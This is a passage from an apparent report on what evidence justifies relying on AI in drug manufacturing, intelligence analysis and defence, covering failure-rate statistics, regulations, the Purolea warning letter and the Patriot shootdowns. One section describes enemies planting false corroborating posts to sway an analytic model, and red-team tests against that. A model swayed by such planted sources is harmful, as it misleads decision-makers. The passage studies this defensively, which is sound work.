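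There were no safety stops in 98 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients had also passed the clinic's usual triage, which excluded emergencies, and all of them went on to see a clinician. A clinic that wanted to let such a system treat patients alone, and could tolerate one serious injury in 10,000 consultations, would need about 30,000 consultations without a serious injury. It would also have to follow up every patient to check that none had occurred.

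## Evidence for reliance in manufacturing

Failure rates are easier to demonstrate in manufacturing than in medicine, intelligence or defence. A factory line that makes 100,000 parts a day produces 30,000 in about seven hours, while a clinic could take years to hold 30,000 consultations. The parts are nearly identical, and the camera, lighting and machine speed stay the same unless someone changes them. Staff usually learn of a mistake quickly and can correct it or stop the line, and nobody alters the parts to evade inspection.

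A defect that nobody finds before shipping can do permanent harm, and stopping a machine isn't always safe, since a robot that suddenly loses power may drop what it is carrying. The time available to correct a mistake depends on what the factory relies on the AI system for. Staff have some time if the system checks product quality, but may have less than a second if it protects people who work near machines.

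### Inspecting parts with a camera

Suppose a line makes 100,000 glass vials a day, and 0.1% of them are defective. An AI system examines a photograph of each vial, detects 98% of the defective ones and wrongly rejects 0.5% of the good ones.

| | Total per day | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective vials | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Good vials | 99,900 | about 99,400 | about 500 |

About one shipped vial in 50,000 is defective, and five out of six rejected vials are good. The factory could have an inspector recheck the rejects and ship the good ones. But if she wrongly passes 5% of the defective ones, about seven defective vials will ship each day instead of two. If a vial costs 20p, rechecking saves at most £100 a day, so it is probably better to throw the rejects away.

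The factory has plenty of good vials, so it can measure the false-reject rate in a day, but it needs defective vials to measure the detection rate. If the system catches all of 149 defective vials, the factory can claim with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula, that the system detects at least 98% of them (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). Even a system that detects 99.5% of defective vials would pass this test only 47% of the time.

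At 100 defects a day, the factory can collect 149 defective vials in two days, but most will have the same few common defects. Suppose one defective vial in 100 is cracked, which could let bacteria into an injectable drug, and the rest have harmless scratches and blemishes. A system that misses every crack and catches everything else detects 99% of defects. It would pass a test on 149 randomly chosen defective vials 22% of the time, because that is how often such a sample contains no cracked vials.

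The factory therefore needs 149 samples of each defect type for which it wants to claim 98% detection. Collecting 149 cracked vials takes about five months if one appears each day, and more than 12 years if one appears each month.

Developers also need some of the cracked vials for training, and repeated photographs of one vial don't count as independent cases. The factory could crack some vials deliberately, but a crack made with a hammer may not look like one caused by uneven cooling. And the cracked vials it already has are the ones its current inspectors noticed. If those inspectors overlook hairline cracks, the test will contain none, and the new system could pass without being able to detect them.

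Some defect types need less than 98% detection. If cracks appear once a month and the factory can accept shipping one cracked vial a year, the system has to catch 11 cracks in 12. To show this, it would have to catch 35 cracked vials without a miss, and collecting that many would still take almost three years. A factory that can't wait could add a leak test for cracks and rely on the camera only for defects common enough to test properly.

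Once the system is in use, staff can easily check it by choosing 20 defective vials that it reliably catches and running them through at the start of every shift. If dirt on the lens makes it miss one in ten, there is an 88% chance that it will miss at least one of the 20. When it does, staff can stop the line and clean the lens.

### Keeping people safe near machines

Suppose a factory wants a camera and a learned model to stop a robot arm whenever someone comes too close. The least strict rate in the SIL 2 band allows one dangerous failure per million hours. To demonstrate that the stop meets this rate, the factory would need three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years for one robot.

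Engineers normally keep safety functions separate from the learned model. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as protective stops, and engineers know how to meet them with conventional equipment. For example, the learned model might choose which part to pick up and how to move the arm, while a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person or object, and simple, verified electronics stop the arm if that distance is too short.

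Ordinary mechanics gives the safe distance. Suppose the scanner and electronics take 0.1 seconds to respond and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in those 0.5 seconds. An arm moving towards her at one metre a second travels 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and about 0.2 metres while braking, so the scanner must trigger the stop while they are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement errors and outstretched hands. The model's decisions don't affect this calculation, provided the electronics also limit the arm's speed.

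This arrangement reduces production somewhat, because the scanner can't distinguish a worker from a stray box and stops the arm for both. The learned model can reduce the number of stops by slowing the arm early when someone seems to be heading towards it. If the model doesn't detect them, the scanner still stops the arm. But the scanner doesn't protect against every hazard. If the model makes the arm grip a part badly, the part could fly off and hit someone well outside the safe distance.

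Some machines use a learned component for the protective function. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, which presents the view of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes a hypothetical forklift truck that uses AI to detect imminent collisions and brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system doesn't recognise him, and only the driver's braking saves him.

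According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), the EU Machinery Regulation has two main requirements for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must always assess them, and the machine must stay within defined safety limits however its behaviour evolves. The Regulation will apply to new machines from 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, which IBF Solutions lists among the dates later corrected.

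Gowling WLG, a law firm, takes this to mean that any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function needs such an assessment. The wording seems narrower, because a model frozen after training doesn't evolve in use. A manufacturer with a frozen model should ask a notified body about this before finishing the design.

The EU has already amended the Machinery Regulation through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus removed machinery from the rules for high-risk systems that apply directly under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements will become part of the Machinery Regulation instead. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Until specific standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act (Taylor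 Wessing, 2026).

The ETUC objects that this leaves workers without equivalent legal protection for two years, since standards can't create duties that the law doesn't contain. But according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for AI built into products until 2 August 2028, so machinery makers wouldn't have had to meet them before then anyway. The greater danger is that the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements.

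### Europe's draft rule for medicines

Drug factories must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules meant to ensure that every batch has the right identity, strength and purity. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates, began consulting on *Annex 22*, a draft annex about AI. Under the draft, companies should use AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, only if the model doesn't keep learning in use (static) and always produces the same output from the same input (deterministic). Generative models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In other applications, qualified staff would be responsible for ensuring that a generative model's output is suitable.

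The vial-inspection system could qualify if its developer froze the model. The factory would have to divide its test samples into subgroups, such as types of defect, with enough samples in each to support its figures. The system would also have to do at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) that most organisations have never measured how often their people make mistakes, so they have nothing to compare the system with.

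The draft attracted about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the European Medicines Agency (EMA) working group of manufacturing inspectors, describes the main objection in the interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (Cuddy and O'Connell, 2026). Companies want regulators to judge each use by its risk rather than by the type of model. Cuddy said the drafting group was considering whether it could make this change.

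The EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. It asked experts how reliably "guardrails", the checks and limits around a model, could catch invented data or wrong recommendations. The EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* records that it also asked whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. Its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of industry associations as leaders of all six topics. The EMA also invited academics, but the agenda gave the most prominent role to associations whose members want to use the technology. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

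The exclusion is still a proposal. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, give early 2027 as the annex's planned publication date. Pharmaceutical Online's article, dated November 2026, describes the annex as a consultation draft.

### A ban or a test of risk?

Drapeau identifies four controls in the draft that a company would struggle to apply to a typical commercial language model. Three are hard to apply for familiar reasons: the training data is secret and may include the test records, the confidence scores are unreliable, and the supplier controls updates. The fourth is explanation, because if a company asks the model why it recommended rejecting a batch, the answer is more generated text and may not describe how the model reached its decision. These are good reasons to exclude such models from critical uses, at least for now.

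A ban is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can find out fairly quickly whether a factory uses a language model to approve batches. Under a risk-based rule, companies would rate their own uses, and the companies with the least expertise would be the most likely to mistake a dangerous use for a safe one.

The argument for a risk-based rule is that determinism has little to do with safety. A deterministic inspection system that misses a crack in an image will miss it every time it processes that image. Developers can make a language model's output much more repeatable by turning off its random sampling, but that doesn't make it more accurate. Drapeau adds that drug companies already rely on tests with variable results, such as measuring a drug's potency on living cells, and on people, whose work varies from day to day. In both cases, the companies measure the variation and keep it within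 limits.

A ban also applies regardless of what happens to the output. For example, a language model might copy figures from batch records into a database, and conventional software might then compare every figure with the file from the original instrument. The risk is small, but the draft could prohibit this use because it affects data integrity.

The comparison with people is limited, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. But Drapeau's four problems are a better basis for a rule than determinism, and a company can address most of them. It can run a model on its own computers so that no supplier can change it. It can test the model on batch records written after training ended, and measure whether low confidence predicts its errors. The company still wouldn't have a trustworthy explanation of each decision, and regulators would have to decide whether good test results could make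 up for that. A rule that kept the controls but dropped the ban might allow few language models at first, but companies would know what they had to fix.

The draft already allows less testing of a model that only advises a person, but the company then has to monitor that person's training and performance, and may have to review every output. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote Pharmaceutical Online's article, describes a case in which reviewing every output failed. A client used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations (departures from normal procedure), and the quality team approved each rating. Months later, a comparison of sites showed that one packaging site had never received a high rating. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it gave lower ratings to reports without words such as "sterile". Each rating had looked plausible by itself,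 so the team also needed to check for patterns across the ratings.

Drapeau suggests testing the person and the system together, as drug companies do when they check for contamination. Operators run the normal filling process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug, so any bacteria that get in will grow. The result applies to the combination of room, equipment and operators. Similarly, a company could check that a named reviewer can spot a made-up reference or an altered fact under normal time pressure, then qualify her to use one version of a system for one task. The company would test her again for each new version.

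### The Purolea letter

A small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan seems to have relied on AI with hardly any review of its work. The owner told FDA inspectors that the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. In a warning letter dated 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA found that the company had broken the rules by failing to check that these documents were accurate and met FDA requirements.

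The company had also sold drugs without first showing that its process reliably made a product of the right quality, a step called process validation. When inspectors pointed this out, the owner replied that she hadn't known about the requirement because, in the FDA's words, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in its GMP duties. The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

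The case is weak evidence about how well AI agents write specifications, because the company would probably have failed its inspection whoever wrote the documents. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes or properly testing its ingredients.

In its letter, the FDA told Purolea, which had stopped making drugs, that if it started again and used AI for GMP work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The FDA therefore accepts that a company may draft specifications with AI if its staff check them. Under the European draft, using a generative model to draft specifications might count as a critical use, because a specification defines the quality the product must have.

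National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) discusses how much review the FDA requires and suggests that the amount could reasonably fall as a company produces better evidence that its AI tool is reliable. The FDA hasn't adopted that rule, and quality staff who may be held responsible for a violation have little reason to risk reviewing less.

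Reading the documents more carefully wouldn't necessarily have helped Purolea, because the AI agent had left out a requirement. A reviewer who didn't know about the requirement could have approved every document without noticing that it was missing. To find the omission, she would have had to start from the regulations and look for each requirement in the company's procedures, just as a tester finds an omitted drug by starting from the patient's record.

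Taken literally, "any output" would require a person to check every decision the vial inspector makes, which would make the inspector pointless. At five seconds a vial, checking 100,000 decisions a day would take about 139 hours of work. The FDA was writing about AI agents that draft procedures and specifications, so it probably didn't intend this, but it hasn't said where the limit is. One sensible approach would be to base the amount of checking on how many products depend on a single output. A wrong decision about a vial affects only that vial, so the factory can test the system thoroughly and then check a sample of its decisions. An expert should check an entire specification before anyone uses it, because one wrong limit can affect every batch for years.

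## Evidence for reliance in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies often cannot check an AI system's judgement the way a factory can re-examine a vial when it doubts the system's decision. Suppose a minister asks whether a foreign leader will invade an ally within six months. If no invasion follows, the leader may never have planned one, or he may have given up when the ally moved its own troops. Historians might not learn which explanation is right for decades, if ever.

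Most of the other properties that vary between sectors are unfavourable too. The leader has good reason to plant false reports. The agency can correct a mistaken assessment, but the minister may already have acted on it. Few outsiders have the clearances to check the argument. The fallback is better, because analysts can usually write the assessment without a model or tell the minister that they don't know. The minister in turn relies on the analysts, because she sees few of their sources.

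### Tasks with and without a right answer to check

Much of an analyst's work does have a right answer that someone can check straight away.

| Task | What a tester can compare it with | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The recording | Error rates on a random sample of real recordings |
| Translation | The original text | The same, with a separate count of errors that change the meaning |
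| Search | The documents the system left out | The share of relevant documents it found |
| Summary | The full documents | Omissions and inventions, counted from an answer key |
| Forecast | The event, months later | A long record of forecasts made before the outcomes |
| Judgement of intentions | Usually nothing | Tests of the sourcing and reasoning |

The methods for testing the hospital's tool also work for the first four tasks. But an analyst who can't read Farsi can't check a Farsi translation, so she relies on it as much as the doctor relies on a summary. The agency has to measure the translation error rate beforehand, by having linguists check translations of real messages full of slang and bad spelling.

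Search is the hardest of the four to test. Suppose a system selects 1,000 of 100,000 intercepted messages, and 80 of them are relevant. Analysts then read 3,000 randomly chosen messages from the 99,000 it left out and find none that are relevant. By the 3/n rule, up to one in 1,000 of the messages left out could be relevant, or 99 in all, so the system may have found fewer than half of the relevant messages.

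A judgement of intentions usually combines checkable facts, such as the movement of three brigades, with an inference that nobody can check. Testers can still alter the inputs, as with the hospital's records, to see whether the inference is stable. The model's conclusion shouldn't change when they word the question as if the minister wanted a particular answer, but it should change when they remove the most important report. A model that passes these tests could still be wrong about the leader's intentions, so the analyst should reach her own judgement from the reports.

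### The US analytic standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for their written assessments in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. The National Intelligence University traces the rules to a 2004 law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

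The directive requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, including any sign of deception, and to separate information from assumptions and judgements. They must consider alternative explanations and say when a judgement has changed. When they state a probability, they must use one of two sets of terms:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
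| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Vague wording can badly mislead readers. In 1961, US military planners thought a plan to invade Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he found encouraging.

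Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. Anyone can say with high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst might put the chance of an invasion at 50% too, but with low confidence, because she has only one doubtful source. The directive doesn't let analysts state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

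In practice, analysts may not use this framework consistently. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used it.

A language model can meet some of these standards more easily than others. It can list alternative explanations for a troop movement in seconds, and a poor suggestion wastes only a little of the analyst's time. It can also cite a report for each statement, but someone still has to check that the report supports the statement. Judging the source is harder, because the reasons to doubt an informant may be in a file that the model never receives. Some of the model's statements may also come from its training text, which nobody can cite.

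Before relying on a model's use of "likely", the agency needs a record showing that the events the model calls likely happen 55% to 80% of the time. Abstention is less useful here than in medicine because, under ICD 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A model could build an excellent record by answering only easy questions, but it would be little help to the minister.

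### Rules for using AI

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, covers AI in US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed it in July 2026. Staff remain responsible for any analysis that uses AI and must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it. Where relevant, agencies must also design AI so that staff can meet the analytic standards in ICD 203.

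The directive requires continuing or periodic tests for unexpected changes in performance, but lets each agency decide how often to run them. It sets no maximum error rate. An agency can also waive the minimum risk-management practices, and normally reports the waiver within three days. Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. A separate standard from December 2024, reported by Federal News Network, sets out how analysts should cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services.

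The UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment sets similar analytic standards, with a "Probability Yardstick" for likelihood and a separate rating for confidence. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, found that the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems. They recommended a formal accreditation programme, with each agency responsible for testing systems on its own problems. They also argued that refusing to use AI could breach the requirement for comprehensive coverage if AI can find things that analysts would miss. This is a good argument for using search tools that have passed a test like the one above, but not for using untested ones.

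### How accurate are human analysts?

Few agencies measure how accurate their forecasts are, but Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts had given numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal drafts between 2005 and 2011, and two outside experts determined what had happened.

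| | Number left |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts in the main analysis | 1,514 |

The analysts did very well, with 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50% and an AUROC of 0.94. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for giving every event the same average probability. They were also underconfident, and their stated probabilities typically differed from how often events happened by about 13 percentage points. Replacing each 75% with 90%, and making similar changes elsewhere on the scale, reduced the gap to about 5 points. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy this correction without first studying their own forecasts.

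The analysts' AUROC was still 0.91 on the forecasts that experts rated harder. Difficulty matters here because few countries start a war in any six months, so the forecasts may have been easy. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts with similar results and found no evidence that easy topics explained the results.

The greater limitation is that nobody scored 40% of the original judgements in the first study. These were either conditional, such as what a leader would do if his ally fell, or explanatory, such as why he had moved his troops. Without scores for them, there is no baseline for many of the judgements that a minister most needs. The study also left out judgements with ambiguous outcomes, but adding them back with partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

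### How long a record does a model need?

Suppose a model has given 200 events an 80% chance and 160 of them happened. The 95% range for its true hit rate is

80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 80% ± 5.5 percentage points

The true rate could be between 74.5% and 85.5%, so the agency can't tell whether the right term is "likely" or "very likely". Narrowing the range to one percentage point either way would take about 6,150 resolved judgements. The Canadian analysts made 1,514 scored forecasts in almost seven years, spread over nine levels of probability.

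A range of 5.5 points either way is too narrow if many of the judgements concern the same war. If the judgements fall into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, 200 of them provide only as much information as about 71 independent ones, and the range widens to about nine points either way.

The judgements that get resolved are also not a random sample, and the unresolved ones are probably vaguer and more secret. If the model gave another 100 events an 80% chance and nobody could establish what happened, its hit rate over all 300 could be as low as 53% or as high as 87%. A minister who acts on a correct warning may also prevent the attack and make the forecast look wrong.

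The supplier may have replaced a model by the time its forecasts about the next six months can be checked. Testers can save time by asking the model about past events, but *AI forecasting in 2026* describes this method as error-prone and notes that many researchers admit that information about the outcome leaked into their tests.

### AI against skilled forecasters

On public questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as highly skilled people. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6.5 points in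 the professionals' favour to 6 in the bots', so one team may still be better than the other, but the bots have clearly improved.

An agency couldn't get this result by averaging whatever models it had. A team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In a separate open competition, the summer Metaculus Cup, AI systems took first, second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

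The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from July 2026. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to this "frozen" baseline, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome. It also points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the benchmark contains only yes-or-no questions, while Good Judgment's clients usually want a range of outcomes and the reasons behind a forecast.

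A more important objection for intelligence is that a model could score well on ForecastBench by staying close to prediction market prices. Some of the benchmark's questions come from these markets, and entrants receive the current price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests. A model would have no such price to follow when asked whether a general has received secret orders.

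Scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. An earlier ForecastBench analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters. That is slightly worse than the Canadian analysts' 0.074, but the analysts answered different questions, chose many of them and had access to classified information. An agency that wants to know whether a model can match its analysts would have to give both the same questions and the same classified reports, and record their answers before anyone knows the outcomes.

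Until an agency has done this, the tournament results support using a model for a second opinion on public events with clear outcomes, such as elections. They are weak evidence of how well a model can judge a leader's intentions from reports the leader may have planted.

### What officials do with an AI's judgement

Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) studied how officials respond to intelligence produced with AI. Two British intelligence bodies commissioned the work. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly from government, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials received a fictional AI system's results about a threat to an election.

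The officials questioned these results much more closely than they would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and thought its results could justify further investigation but not high-stakes action. They were more willing to trust AI when other sources that people could interpret agreed with it. Technical knowledge varied so much that the experts led the discussion and others were left out of parts of it.

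The officials' caution about causes was sensible, since events are usually easier to check. But the system was imaginary, so the exercise couldn't show whether they trusted it too much or too little. They also knew that researchers were watching, and may have been more careful than they would be on a busy day.

Hughes and colleagues recommend short briefings before important decisions, and technical details for officials who ask. They suggest that most final assessments need only mention that AI was used. Analysts would reduce the technical measurements to the model's accuracy and past consistency, then combine these into one confidence rating. Combining them may hide too much, because a model can be consistently wrong.

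Research on how analysts use a model's stated uncertainty is at an early stage. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reviews existing research and proposes an experiment.

### Circular reporting and planted sources

The officials' preference for corroboration is reasonable only if the other sources are independent. In circular reporting, one source's claim returns through several channels and looks like corroboration. For example, an exile tells an intelligence officer that tanks will cross the border in May. He tells a journalist the same story, and an allied agency reads the article and passes on a summary without naming its source. The officer's agency now has three reports, all from one man.

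The effect on a judgement can be large. Suppose the analyst initially puts the chance of an invasion at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each report is four times as likely to appear if an invasion is coming. One report raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Three independent reports raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If all three come from the exile, the estimate should still be 50%.

Analysts can sometimes recognise a repeated report by an odd phrase or a misspelt name. A language model that summarises or translates the report will probably remove these clues, and a second model may then treat the summary as a new source. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can build up when one model's output becomes another's input. They also describe a loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects, and the model's confidence then rises because the new data share its bias.

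The labels that ICD 505 requires help only a little. A label shows that AI influenced a report, but not where the claim came from, and agencies can leave it off to protect a source. Newspapers and foreign governments don't have to follow the directive. Attaching a code for the original source to every translation and summary would help more, because software could then count sources instead of reports. An ally that can't reveal its source could still confirm whether two reports have the same one.

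An enemy can also create false corroboration. With a language model, one person can write 500 posts posing as different residents who all describe a quiet barracks, and a system that gives weight to how many reports agree will be easy to fool. The CETaS study didn't cover attacks on AI systems, so an agency has to test for them itself. It can have a separate team plant false documents in a copy of its archive and see whether the model's conclusion changes.

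If the model resists all 60 attempts, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit of 5% on the attacks' success rate, but only for attacks like those the team tried. An enemy who finds an attack that works will use it again, so the team should keep looking for new methods. It should also have the same model to practise on, because the enemy may have it too. If the team can reverse the model's conclusion with a dozen invented posts, analysts shouldn't use that conclusion on any question that matters to the enemy, though they could still use the model to translate the posts.

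## Evidence for reliance in defence

Armed forces face the same deliberate deception as intelligence agencies, but usually have less time to assess it. An enemy who learns that a drone recognises tanks by their shape can cover its own tanks in branches or build many plywood copies. The drone's test results then no longer apply, because the conditions it was tested in have changed.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how marines spent six days walking around while engineers taught a camera system to detect people. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. More recordings of people walking would only have made the engineers more confident in a detection rate that didn't hold for marines trying to evade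 the system. An out-of-distribution detector might have flagged the marine dressed as a tree, but an enemy can also look for disguises that fool the detector.

Most of the sector's other properties are also unfavourable. Errors are often irreversible, and a force that destroys the wrong building may never learn who was inside. Realistic trials are scarce because they are expensive and no test range has the enemy's newest equipment or a city full of civilians. Most of the people who judge the evidence work for the armed forces, and much of that evidence is secret. Failing to act can also lead to deaths, so switching the system off isn't always a safe fallback.

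### From spare parts to targets

Many military uses of AI are much easier to evaluate. Suppose an army uses a model to predict which trucks will soon need a new gearbox. Mechanics find out within weeks whether it was right, a mistake usually wastes a spare part or causes a delay, and planners can run the model alongside their existing method without acting on its predictions. A planning aid that suggests a supply route is also fairly easy to check, because an officer can look up whether each bridge will bear the trucks' weight. Relying on either tool becomes riskier in combat, when a late delivery can leave a unit without ammunition.

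Selecting targets combines nearly all the difficulties. Some tools come close to doing this even though they don't choose the targets. If a model summarises what an army knows about a building, and the officer who approves strikes has two minutes and no other source, she relies on the summary completely. The most dangerous error may be leaving something out, such as a report that families have moved into the basement.

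### When real targets are rare

Suppose a recogniser examines 10,000 objects in drone images, and 20 of the objects are real targets. It flags 95% of the targets (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of the other objects (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 20 targets | 19 | 1 |
| 9,980 other objects | about 100 | about 9,880 |

Only 19 of about 119 alerts are correct, or roughly one in six. A supplier could still truthfully describe the recogniser as 99% accurate. For 95% of the alerts to be correct, the recogniser could wrongly flag only one of the 9,980 other objects. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that would require testing it on about 30,000 harmless objects without a false alarm.

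A second sensor that confirms 95% of the real targets and 1% of the false ones would leave about 18 real targets and one false one. But if the two sensors share a weakness and the second confirms 30% of the false targets, fewer than four in ten confirmed targets would be real. An officer who sees only the flagged image isn't an independent check either, and automation bias makes the officer even more likely to confirm a false target.

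The enemy can also change the proportions by adding decoys. If the recogniser flags 80% of 200 decoys, it produces 160 more false alerts, and only about one alert in 15 is right, even though it performs on ordinary objects exactly as it did in the test.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shows how these problems can combine, although it used rules written by engineers instead of a learned model. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them, and it can fire with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a missile hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members, and on 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

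In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's computer had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria for recognising such missiles covered types from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information from other units. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

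A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 on the Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The Patriot had been designed for heavy missile attacks, but it engaged only nine ballistic missiles, and nearly everything it detected was friendly.

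Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500. Showing beforehand that the rate was no higher would have taken about 61,500 realistic flights without a loss, more than any exercise could provide. But testing had exposed one important cause. The task force found that the Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. The tests did not show how several known kinds of weakness would combine in a crowded sky when a battery was cut off from other units. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

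### Rules on testing and human judgement

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. For a ship's defences, exercising that judgment might mean deciding when to switch them on and where they may fire.

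The 2023 version requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses feasible countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. If its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. They need not approve certain supervised defences against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

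The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It also exempts from senior review weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The recogniser above could therefore be exempt if an officer confirmed each alert, even if she confirmed nearly all of them without checking them properly.

The UK's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover everything from office software to weapons and require more work on riskier systems. Each defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and test systems throughout their lives. A separate policy from 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As with "appropriate" in the American directive, whoever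 applies the phrase must largely decide what it requires.

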